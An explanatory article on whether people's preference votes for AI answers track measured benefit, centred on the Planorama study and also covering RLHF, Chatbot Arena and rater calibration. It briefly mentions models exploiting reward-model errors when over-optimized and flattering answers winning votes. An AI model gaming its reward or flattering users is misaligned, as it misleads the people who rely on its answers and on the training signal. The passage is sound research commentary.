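# Can people tell which AI explanation or plan is better for them?

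## What it means to judge an AI answer well

Companies that build AI language models ask people to compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. Developers use very large numbers of these picks to rank their models and train new ones. This practice assumes that people usually pick the answer that helps them more. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by letting people use the answers and measuring what they then solve, learn or gain.

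The assumption fails for a pair of plans from *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025). The study gave people maths and trivia questions with step-by-step plans from four 2024 language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama-3 405B). In one question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making 4 free throws (worth a point each) and 5 two-pointers in every game. How many three-pointers does she average per game?

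Plan A works with totals. The user subtracts the 60 points from free throws and the 150 from two-pointers, divides the remaining 135 by 3 to get 45 three-pointers, and then divides by 15 games to get 3 per game. Plan B divides by the number of games first. The player scores 23 points a game, 14 of them from free throws and two-pointers, so the remaining 9 points come from 3 three-pointers. Both plans are correct, and both leave the arithmetic to the user.

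Most people who compared the two plans picked plan A. The experimenters assigned the plans at random, regardless of what people had picked, and 30% of those given plan A got the right answer on their first try, compared with everyone given plan B. Balepur and colleagues suspect that people preferred plan A because it felt familiar, since common advice is to add things up before dividing. Each maths plan in their study had only about nine users on average, and they chose this pair from cases where most people had picked the less helpful plan, so it is only an illustration.

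### Three things that go by the name of helpfulness

Someone could call either plan "the more helpful one" and have a point, because the word covers several things.

A *preference judgement* is a person's statement of which output is better, or how good one output is, usually made after reading the output but before using it. What a person believes after using an output is separate from this judgement. Someone who followed plan A and reached an answer may feel that the plan helped, but she can't check this by solving the same problem afresh with plan B, because she already knows the answer. *Measured benefit* is what the output actually did for the person who used it, such as correct answers, time saved, material learned, or well-being some weeks later. To find out which of two outputs has the greater benefit, an experimenter normally has to give them to different people at random and compare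 the results.

Researchers easily slip from one of these meanings to another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, wrote that helpful models "should help the user solve their task", which concerns benefit. But they measured helpfulness mainly by how often their hired raters preferred a model's outputs.

Measuring benefit also requires choosing which benefit to measure. An explanation that helps a student finish the homework in a minute may teach nothing, so whether it was the better explanation depends on whether the student wanted to finish the homework or learn the material. People can also reasonably want things that test scores don't measure, such as a pleasant tone. A preference that fails to predict a benefit is a mistake only if the person was trying to choose the answer that provided that benefit.

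### How the judgements are collected

The usual method is the *pairwise comparison*, in which a person sees two outputs for the same request and picks one or declares a tie. The best-known source of these comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and then votes for one, calls it a tie or rejects both. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that this prevents people from voting on a model's reputation. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one grading standard.

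A visitor may keep chatting before she votes, and a programmer could run the code first, but the vote doesn't show whether they did.

A rating is a score for a single output. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, their raters graded overall quality from 1 to 7. For training, the raters ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply collects the least information, since it records a verdict on one answer, only from users who choose to press it, and shows them no alternative.

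### From judgements to a trained model

Developers cannot ask a person about every answer that a model writes during training, so they build a substitute. A *reward model* is a model that learns from preference judgements to score outputs in place of a human rater. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out one number. The link between numbers and picks is a formula that statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s, the Bradley-Terry model. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

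P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model pair by pair to make people's actual picks more probable. The penalty for each pair is −log P(the answer people preferred), which is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. In the InstructGPT work, the reward model predicted the picks of raters it had learned from 72% of the time and those of new raters 70% of the time. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the model predicted a rater's picks nearly as well as another rater would have.

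The next step is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that raters are predicted to prefer. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. They added a penalty that kept the model from drifting too far from where it started, because a model optimized too strongly for the score ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. This process doesn't measure whether the answers solve users' problems.

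RLHF makes up a smaller share of training now than it did in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one part of a longer process. Models first learn the question-and-answer format from examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, as it can for many maths and coding tasks. Some methods learn directly from preference pairs, without a reward model. According to Lambert, preference data still mainly shape style and subtler qualities that are hard to specify, and the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective".

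### From judgements to a leaderboard

A leaderboard uses the same formula, with one score per model instead of one per answer. Chiang and colleagues find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then rank the models by those scores. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million.

The project has since become a company. LMArena (2026), as it was then called, said in a January press release that it had more than 5 million monthly users and that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. Labs do pay for the service, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported annualized revenue of $100 million in June. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* also ranks models by people's votes.

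On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses votes from a reward model to give a new model a provisional place on the leaderboard before enough visitors have voted. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past comparisons, and says it predicts human picks 8–10% more accurately than *AI judges*, meaning general language models (here GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models) prompted to compare outputs. For models released after April 2026, a period its training data did not cover, AutoEval's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. That test measures agreement with human votes, so if people lean towards the less useful answer, a reward model that predicts their votes well will too.

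### Scoring the person who judges

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the preferred output is also the one with the greater measured benefit. A declared tie counts one half, as Balepur and colleagues count it, since a rater who tossed a coin would be right half the time:

ranking accuracy = (right picks + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A tie counts as half a right pick, so someone who picks the better output in five pairs, calls two pairs a tie and picks the worse output in three scores 60%. Guessing would score 50% on average. Pairs in which both outputs did equally well must be excluded because they have no right answer.

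The measurement of benefit can also be wrong, particularly with only a few users per output, and this moves raters' measured accuracy towards 50%. Suppose the experiment misidentifies the better output in a fifth of pairs, independently of the rater's errors. A rater who is always right would then score 80%, and one who is right 80% of the time would score 68%. A result just above chance may therefore reflect poor judgement, poor measurement of benefit or both.

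People can also say how sure they are, and two questions then arise about their confidence. *Calibration* is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right: of the picks that somebody makes at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The simplest summary is *overconfidence*, which is average confidence minus accuracy. It can hide errors that cancel out. A person who is 90% sure of half her picks and 50% sure of the rest, and right 70% of the time in both groups, has an overconfidence of zero while being 20 points off everywhere. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, therefore use expected calibration error, which sorts judgements into groups by confidence and averages the gaps without regard to their direction:

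calibration error = sum over groups of (share of judgements in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence or ratings to good outputs than to bad ones. For picks between pairs, it asks whether a person is surer when she is right than when she is wrong. Set each right pick against each wrong pick and count how often the right one had the higher confidence, with half a point where the two are equal:

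discrimination = (right pick higher + ½ × equal) / (number of right picks × number of wrong picks)

This is the "area under the curve", or AUC. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives equal confidence no credit, but it needs the half point if somebody who always reports the same number is to come out at chance.)

Three imaginary raters each compare ten pairs and pick the more useful output six times.

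| Rater | Confidence in the 6 right picks | Confidence in the 4 wrong picks | Ranking accuracy | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% every time | 80% every time | 60% | 20 points | 0.50 |
| Tom | 60% every time | 60% every time | 60% | 0 points | 0.50 |
| Ruth | 90% five times, 50% once | 90% once, 50% three times | 60% | 14 points | 0.79 |

Ines is too sure of herself. Tom is calibrated overall, but neither he nor anyone reading his votes can tell his good choices from his bad ones. Ruth is worse calibrated than Tom but much more useful. If we keep only the six picks she made at 90% confidence, five of them (83%) are right. A developer can correct for a rater who always overstates her confidence by the same amount, but can't use confidence that doesn't vary with whether the rater is right.

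### Who is judging

A *rater* is anyone who judges outputs, and raters differ in what they know. A user with a real need knows what she meant by her request, what she has already tried and what she intends to do with the answer. She often doesn't know the subject, which is why she asked. Arena's voters resemble this user in that they write their own requests, but Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. The answer may matter little to such people.

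Paid crowd annotators have written guidelines and practice in comparing many similar answers, but they don't know the user's purpose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them by a screening test and asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted. In their paper on the model, Ouyang and colleagues concede that this guess could differ from what the user intended. Annotators often lack subject knowledge as well. Steyvers and colleagues recruited people online to answer multiple-choice questions, some at professional level, and showed them an answer from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. People went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

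Experts can tell whether an answer is true, given time. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of Arena votes and asked graduate students to judge the same pairs of answers blind, using a search engine to check the facts. Each pair took three to five minutes. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of the difference to voters who had missed factual errors, and much of the disagreement among students to requests with no single correct answer. They concluded that the votes are of decent quality.

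The test was easy, though. Every pair set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the students gave GPT-4-Turbo win rates of 82% to 89%. Someone who always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with the students about as often as the real voters did. Agreement between raters also doesn't measure how accurately they rank answers. Most people agreed about the basketball plans. An expert can catch a false statement in an answer, but both of those plans were correct, and they differed in how well people did the sums when using them.

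## Three views of what users' judgements are worth

Researchers disagree about how well users' preferences indicate which AI answers measurably help them. Some treat users' judgements as the right measure of an answer, or at least the best one available. Others think that people who judge an answer just from reading it mostly judge how it looks. Those in the middle think people judge well under certain conditions, which researchers can identify. Few people hold any of these views without reservations, and several of the works below contain arguments for more than one.

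### The case for trusting users

The case for relying on users' judgements rests partly on users knowing their own aims. Someone who asks for a plan for learning Spanish may have a holiday in three weeks or an exam in a year, and only she knows which. Chiang and colleagues, who wanted Arena's votes to reflect real use, pointed out that for many complex tasks a definitive correct answer is "sometimes unattainable". Other people can't write a test to replace the user's vote if they don't know what she wanted the answer for.

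Judging is also easier than producing. This argument goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who wanted to train systems on tasks where people can "*recognize* the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* showed that modern neural networks could learn from a practical number of human comparisons. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. It would have been hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, but anyone can recognize one. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

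Unlike most later work, the experiment also had an independent check on the raters. The standard robot tasks and games came with scores, which the researchers hid from the learning system. With 700 comparisons, the system did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as when it learned from the score directly. People's comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than comparisons computed from the score, and at worst about half as efficient. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, which taught the system more than the game's own points did.

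This is good evidence that people can judge what they see. But a rater who watches a robot land on its feet has seen the result, which someone reading a plan has not. The original robot tasks also penalized large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because raters can't see torques in a video, so they tested the raters only against the visible part of what the tasks had originally rewarded.

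People who trust users' judgements don't claim that each one is right. They expect the errors to cancel over many raters. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, which changes the Bradley-Terry formula to

P(a rater picks A) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)) + 0.05

A two-point lead then gives A an 84% chance of being picked instead of 88%, and even a hopeless answer wins 5% of the time. Errors like these favour neither side, so they matter less as more comparisons are collected. Arena had an average of about 8,000 votes per model by January 2024. Combining raters' picks also helped in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Agreement with the researchers' own judgements rose from 72% to 77% when they used the most common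 pick of three hired raters instead of one rater's pick. Adding votes or raters helps only if the raters make different mistakes.

The alternatives to asking people may also be worse. Researchers used to score summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their raters' picks about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only on examples, and about 50% of the time, or chance, on summaries from a model trained with human feedback. Because the raters' picks were the standard, this comparison can't show that they were right. But a company that stops asking people what they prefer has to optimize something else. Stiennon and colleagues gave the example of YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait, and hoped that learning directly from preferences would bring such products closer to human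 well-being.

The most recent large collection of evidence for this view comes from Prolific, which has an interest in the answer because it sells researchers access to human participants. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and the US talked to pairs of anonymous models about whatever mattered to them and then compared the two. Among 50,769 votes with a clear winner, more effective answers that didn't rely on length or flattery won about 2.5 times for every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Prolific concludes that the crowd has more taste than researchers assume. However, AI models scored how effective the answers were, and nobody measured what people went on to do with them. Prolific also found that flattery still won some votes, and that a model can be "more correct and less preferred".

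### Why agreement between raters doesn't show benefit

The early work on language models had no hidden game score to check the raters against, so researchers reported how often raters agreed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives the usual definition of agreement, which is the probability that two different judges, picked at random, make the same choice on a random question. Researchers can count ties or leave them out, so rates from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

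Three OpenAI projects brought this kind of training to language models. The earliest, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), asked raters to pick the best of four outputs.

| Work | Whose picks | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with each other | about 60% | 25% |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with hired raters, on summaries | 46% | 25% |
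| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers with hired raters, on the sentiment of a text | 38% | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with hired raters | 77% | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Hired raters with each other | 72% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied the training data | 72.6% | 50% |
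| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied no training data | 77.3% | 50% |

Some of this agreement came from how the researchers trained and selected the raters. In the 2019 project, the hired raters had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters on examples, told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why, kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough, and dismissed the weakest. The 77% rate shows that the raters had learned the researchers' standard, which was a summary "as good as possible, according to our judgments".

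Even agreement that nobody has trained into the raters is compatible with any level of benefit from very high to very low. Suppose that each of two raters has a probability p of picking the more useful output, and that they judge separately. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73% fits a p of 84%, but it fits a p of 16% equally well, in which case the raters would mostly agree on the less useful output. Raters could also agree 73% of the time with a ranking accuracy of 50%. This would happen if, in each pair, 84% of raters chose the more familiar-looking plan, and that plan was the more useful one in exactly half of the pairs.

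The rate at which raters agree limits how accurate they can be. If randomly chosen raters who judge separately agree 73% of the time, they can't be right more than about 84% of the time on average, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever two disagree. Low agreement is therefore a reason to doubt individual judgements, but high agreement doesn't show that the option people prefer is better for them.

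Researchers who train models on human judgements have acknowledged the limits of those judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it, since their approval doesn't show that their judgements captured "what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their method could fit a model to a particular group's preferences. They explicitly did not claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves were the right source of those preferences.

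### The case that people judge appearance

Balepur and colleagues object to the assumption that people can pick what helps them by looking at it, arguing that some flaws in a plan appear only when somebody carries it out. One of their trivia questions asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. The plan that people preferred told the user to find the country with a single search. When one user tried this, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about "Super Smash". The other plan split the job into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer.

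A person comparing those plans on a screen can't know how the search tool will respond. The single search looks quicker, and it would have been if it had worked. Reading both plans more carefully wouldn't have helped much, which is why Balepur and colleagues say the problem isn't the users' fault. How well a plan works also depends on how the person carries it out. She may follow correct steps and still make a mistake, and a plan that leaves less room for mistakes doesn't necessarily look better.

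The argument also applies to explanations. A reader can follow a clear explanation line by line and feel that she understands, because everything she needs is in front of her. But when she votes, she has no evidence about whether she could solve a similar problem tomorrow without the text. The explanation may even be easy to read because it includes the reasoning she needed to practise doing herself.

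Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, have a more ordinary worry, that people could check many of the things that matter in an answer but don't because checking takes effort. Raters notice fluent writing at once, but they have to look up a date to find out that it's false. They want to make their task easier, so they tend to rely on what they can see quickly.

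Hosking and colleagues suggest two ways this could distort even an evaluation that looks careful. Raters may form an overall impression early and let it affect their responses to specific questions, so that an answer they dislike also seems more likely to contain factual errors. They may also treat a confident tone or complex vocabulary as a sign that the writer knows the subject, as people do when they judge speakers. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, which used models from 2023, raters missed more errors in assertively written answers.

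A developer could reduce the effort problem by paying raters for more time and giving them a search engine, but raters still couldn't foresee what will happen when somebody uses the answer. The two problems need different remedies, although both lead raters to vote for answers that merely look good.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it required "too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used", and instead asked about things raters could see in the text, such as whether it denigrated a protected group. Helpfulness also depends on how an output is used, but they kept measuring it by raters' preferences.

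Appearance is still of some use as a guide. A reader can see straight away that an answer has refused her request or misunderstood it, and a plan that looks confusing may well confuse the people who use it. When models were weak, raters could probably tell many good answers from bad ones by faults like these. Such faults are less useful for choosing between two fluent answers that both address the request, a choice that raters now face more often.

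### The case that it depends on the conditions

If people judge backflips well and search plans badly, a natural question is how the tasks differ. Stiennon and colleagues considered a similar question in 2020. They noted that anyone can catch an inaccurate summary of a news article by reading the article, but they expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot. They were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output.

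A judgement might be reliable if the rater can check the answer, or if she has seen what it does. The summary project met the second condition in a small way. Before the raters saw a Reddit post, they read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that they might have missed if they had already known the story. It also briefly put them in the position of the summary's intended reader, who would have only the summary to go on.

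The amount of context people see also affects their judgements. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare. In the game Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, and the researchers suspected that the short clips had confused the raters. The same method had worked in other games, so the failure probably had more to do with what the raters could see than with people's general ability to judge games.

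Expertise is the remedy people propose most often. Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip requests that required knowledge they lacked. Hosking and colleagues expect that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters would reduce the influence of first impressions, though not remove it. Balepur and colleagues suggest asking teachers to judge material meant for learning, and training users to resist superficial cues. They also propose measuring actual results in selected cases, since doing so for every answer would cost too much.

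Stiennon and colleagues proposed training AI systems to help people evaluate outputs quickly and accurately. The researchers' own comparisons of summaries suggest that help could make a large difference. They agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% when they had discussed the pair. The discussion may have drawn attention to details that one of them had missed, or one researcher may simply have been more persuasive. The agreement rate would be the same in either case, so a test of assistance has to measure whether people choose more useful outputs, not only whether they agree more.

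This middle position is appealing because it can explain both the successes and the failures. But if someone names the missing condition only after a judgement has turned out wrong, the theory can explain any result. To be useful, it has to predict, before anyone measures the benefit, which judgements will be accurate.

The conditions may also be rare where people most need them. A user who could easily check an answer often wouldn't have needed to ask, and a beginner can't become an expert before choosing a tutor. A single condition isn't always enough, either. A rater who checked the two basketball plans for errors still wouldn't have known which one to choose.

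### Is it paternalistic to overrule what people prefer?

If researchers find an answer that helps people more than the one they prefer, should a developer train the model to give it? Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing only for what helps users could have a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect.

There are three reasons for this objection besides a dislike of being lectured. Researchers may measure accuracy and speed when the user wanted company, amusement or a rough idea. For personal advice, there may be no agreed measure at all. And a company that claims to know better than people what is good for them could use that claim to justify whatever suits the company.

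This objection is much stronger if the developer overrules a person's aim, rather than just her guess about how to reach it. Balepur and colleagues asked people to choose the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, and paid bonuses to the users who were best at doing so. Someone who picked the less helpful plan was wrong by a standard she had been given and had reason to care about, so giving her the other plan wouldn't force a different goal on her. An Arena vote is harder to interpret this way, because visitors don't state their goals.

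Balepur and colleagues reply that developers can still "cook/season" the vegetables to the user's taste. A model could give the more useful plan in the style a person likes or, where two plans are equally useful, the one she prefers. This works when the property people like, such as a friendly tone, is different from the one that helps them, such as a sensible order of steps.

Sometimes people like an explanation for the same property that makes it less beneficial. A student may prefer an explanation because it gives away the answer, and changing its tone won't give her the practice she misses. The least paternalistic option is probably to tell her how other students fared with each kind of explanation and let her choose. She may reasonably choose the one that gives the answer so that she can finish her homework sooner.

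The existing system doesn't simply defer to users either. For InstructGPT, hired raters made the choices, following instructions that OpenAI wrote. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. Paying customers also influenced the model by supplying the requests, and the researchers warn that a customer might want to maximize the time people spend on a platform when those people don't want that. So replacing some of these judgements with measured results wouldn't necessarily take a decision away from users, because in many cases they weren't making it.

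### What the disagreement turns on

No experiment can settle what people ought to want from an AI system. But the three views also disagree about several matters of fact:

- When people know what they are trying to achieve, how often do they pick the output that helps them achieve it? Those who trust users expect ranking accuracy to be well above 50%, after allowing for errors in measuring the benefit. Those who think that people judge appearance expect it to be close to chance in many tasks, even where raters agree. The answer could differ between plans, explanations and personal advice.
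- Do different people make different mistakes, or do the same features of an answer mislead most of them? Adding more raters helps in the first case but can't correct a shared error.
- Are people less confident when they are wrong? If they are, developers could give more weight to the judgements that people are sure of, and users could learn when to check an answer before relying on it.
- What happens when a developer trains a model on these judgements? A slight preference for the wrong thing might stay slight, or the model might learn to exploit it.
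- Do checking, expertise, assistance or experience of the result make people choose more useful outputs, and at what cost? The middle position depends on this more than the other two do, since conditions that nobody can afford to provide wouldn't make ordinary judgements any more reliable.

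## Do people prefer the plans that help them?

Balepur and colleagues tested whether people prefer the more helpful of two plans. On a website called Planorama, 126 people compared pairs of plans and followed plans to answer questions. The plan that most people preferred was also the more helpful one in 52% of the maths pairs and 56% of the trivia pairs, where guessing would score 50%. But only a handful of people used each plan, so the researchers must often have misidentified the more helpful one, and people may judge plans better than these figures suggest.

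### How Planorama worked

The researchers collected 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that required several facts in a row, such as who performed a song, whom the singer married and which country the spouse is a citizen of. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong without a plan, then checked them twice by hand to fix ambiguous wording and wrong answers. Each of the four models wrote two plans for about a quarter of the questions. The researchers prompted the models to make the plans quick to follow, to vary their strategy, detail or length, and not to reveal the answer or any intermediate result. A typical plan had about three steps.

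Planorama's users had to do the work themselves, so a plan's benefit depended partly on what they did with it. An ordinary chatbot would have given its own answer and left them to decide whether to believe it.

A participant saw a question and its two plans, which were shown in random order. She picked the plan she thought would help her answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. The site then gave her one of the two plans at random and revealed its steps one at a time. She had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths questions or a Wikipedia search for trivia. She could try again after a wrong answer, but the researchers counted only a correct first attempt as a success. They also recorded how long she took.

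Participants followed plans assigned to them at random. If they had followed the plans they picked, a plan that appealed to skilled people would have looked more helpful than it was. About a third of the participants followed plans without comparing them first, and they did about as well as the others, so comparing plans probably didn't affect performance.

Participants earned course credit or $1 a question, and the twelve who were most accurate and fastest won another $50 each. They therefore had a reason to solve the questions but little reason to choose carefully between plans, because their choice didn't affect which plan they got. Balepur and colleagues included two comparisons in which one plan was clearly wrong, though, and excluded the seven people who failed these or similar checks. The study cost $4,000 and produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 uses of a plan.

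### Separating the plan from the person using it

Since nobody could test both plans for a question, each plan had its own small group of users, and one group might happen to be better at maths. The researchers corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test-takers are and how difficult the questions are at the same time. In Planorama, each combination of a question and a plan counts as one test item:

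P(correct first attempt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sharpness × (skill − difficulty)))

The model assigns each person a skill and each item a difficulty and a sharpness, which determines how much a difference in skill changes the chance of success. Suppose the sharpness is 1 and two plans for the same question have difficulties of 0 and 1. A strong user with a skill of 1 succeeds 73% of the time with the easier plan and 50% of the time with the harder one. A weak user with a skill of −1 succeeds 27% and 12% of the time. If strong users happened to get the harder plan and weak users the easier one, the harder plan would have the better success rate, 50% against 27%. The model can correct for this because people answer many questions, so it can estimate each person's skill.

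A second equation covers speed. For people who answered correctly, the expected logarithm of their time rises with the item's difficulty and falls with their skill:

expected log time = base + sharpness × (difficulty − skill)

Each item has a single underlying difficulty, which the model rescales for each equation. The plan with the lower difficulty is the more helpful of the pair, since it let people answer more accurately, more quickly or both. Balepur and colleagues also ranked the plans by success rate alone, by time alone and by a simple average of users' results. People's preferences didn't accurately predict the more helpful plan under any of these definitions.

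### How often the preferred plan was the better one

The researchers tested people's preferences and several automatic substitutes for them. They asked GPT-4o to judge which plan would help a person more, showing it the plans in both orders and recording a tie if its choice changed. They scored the plans with six reward models that had done well on a standard test. They also had GPT-4o follow the plans itself, as an agent with a calculator or a search tool, to see whether the plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people.

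| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan each reward model scored higher (range over six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| The plan that worked better for the GPT-4o agent | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 pairs, random guessing would score between about 42% and 58% in 19 experiments out of 20. Both human results are inside that range. GPT-4o's lead over people is too small to show that it was the better judge, although Balepur and colleagues suggest that a third party who isn't doing the task might be less biased. The study produced 18 results of this kind, counting each reward model separately, so one would probably fall outside the range by luck. Only the agent's 62.7% on trivia is far enough above chance to be convincing.

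The agent did best on trivia, plausibly because it had to search Wikipedia much as people did and so could run into some of the same dead ends. A judge who only reads the plans can't discover those dead ends.

The reward models agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of pairs, and with the human majority on 53% to 67%. They were much worse at finding the plan that helped people, and worse still at predicting which plan would help the agent, scoring 35% to 43%, which is below chance. Using them to train a model to write plans for agents could therefore make its plans less useful. Plan length may explain the poor predictions for the agent in trivia, where the models that judged plans tended to favour more steps and the agent did worse with more steps.

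People don't seem to have been choosing plans that suited them personally. Balepur and colleagues tested whether a plan that was less helpful for most people could still be better for the minority who preferred it. People were about equally accurate and fast whether the site happened to give them the plan they had chosen or the one they had rejected.

### What people liked about the plans

The researchers measured five visible properties of each plan: the number of steps, the average number of words per step, how many words it shared with the question, how varied its vocabulary was, and a standard readability score. They then used linear regression to see how well differences in these properties predicted people's preferences and which plan was more helpful. The table gives the share of the variation that the properties explained, adjusted for the number of properties.

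| What the researchers tried to predict | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 12% | 14% |
| Helpfulness to people | none | 5% |
| Preferences of GPT-4o and the reward models | 37% | 58% |
| Helpfulness to the agent | under 1% | 3% |

People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. For each extra step, a plan's lead in the share of votes was 12 points smaller in maths and 8 points smaller in trivia. In trivia, people preferred plans that reused words from the question. In maths, they preferred plans with less varied vocabulary, perhaps because repeating words such as "find" and "calculate" makes a plan look orderly.

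The five properties explained less than 15% of the variation in people's preferences, so these figures don't show that people chose mainly by appearance. The properties predicted the models' preferences much better. People preferred brevity, and in trivia, plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step did help more. GPT-4o and the reward models tended to prefer trivia plans with more steps. The measure of helpfulness contains a lot of random error, so no set of properties could have predicted it very well.

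Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 pairs in which most people had preferred the less helpful plan. One was the cricket question about the Auckland Aces, where the preferred plan failed because of a search that nobody could have tested just by reading the plan. Another question asked for notable works by the film director Andrew Stanton. Everyone who used the plan to find his "major films" succeeded on the first attempt. The preferred plan was to find his "biggest box office hit", and 67% of the people who used it succeeded. Five people searched for almost exactly those words and landed on the page for *John Carter*, a box-office flop.

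In one pair of maths plans, everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer. The other plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result, which may have put people off. People could have caught the mistake in the preferred plan, unlike the failed searches, by working through the steps before they chose.

The basketball plans from the beginning differ in how much arithmetic they require. Plan B divides by the number of games first, so its numbers are smaller and there is less to keep track of. Plan A is easy to get wrong. Even the paper's own summary of it leaves out the division by 3 and gives the points from three-pointers as 45 instead of 135.

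If ten people used each plan, two equally good plans would differ by this much (30% against 100%) by chance only about three times in a thousand. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for a single pair, but it is less unlikely here because the researchers picked this example from 129.

Many of the plans that failed were correct, like plan A. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent on the least helpful plans, and found that most failures came from mistakes in carrying out a correct step. In one plan, a step was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the cost per bracelet. Someone counted six letters instead of seven and got 12 instead of 14.

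### How reliable are the labels?

Slips like the miscounted letters also make it hard to tell which of two plans is better. The 4,388 uses come to about seven for each of the 600 plans, although an appendix table gives averages of nine in maths and eight in trivia. People answered between 80% and 88% of the questions correctly, so a typical plan had only one or two failures. One user's carelessness could therefore determine which plan the study labelled as more helpful.

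Suppose one plan succeeds 90% of the time and another 80% of the time, and eight people use each. The better plan will have more successes in 58% of such experiments, the same number in 25%, and fewer in 17%. If a coin toss settles the ties, the experiment will identify the better plan about 70% of the time. The actual study also considered how long people took, which should have made its labels more reliable. But the labels would be less reliable for plans whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

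If a share L of the labels are right, and people pick the truly better plan in a share r of pairs, then their picks will match the labels this often:

observed accuracy = L × r + (1 − L) × (1 − r)

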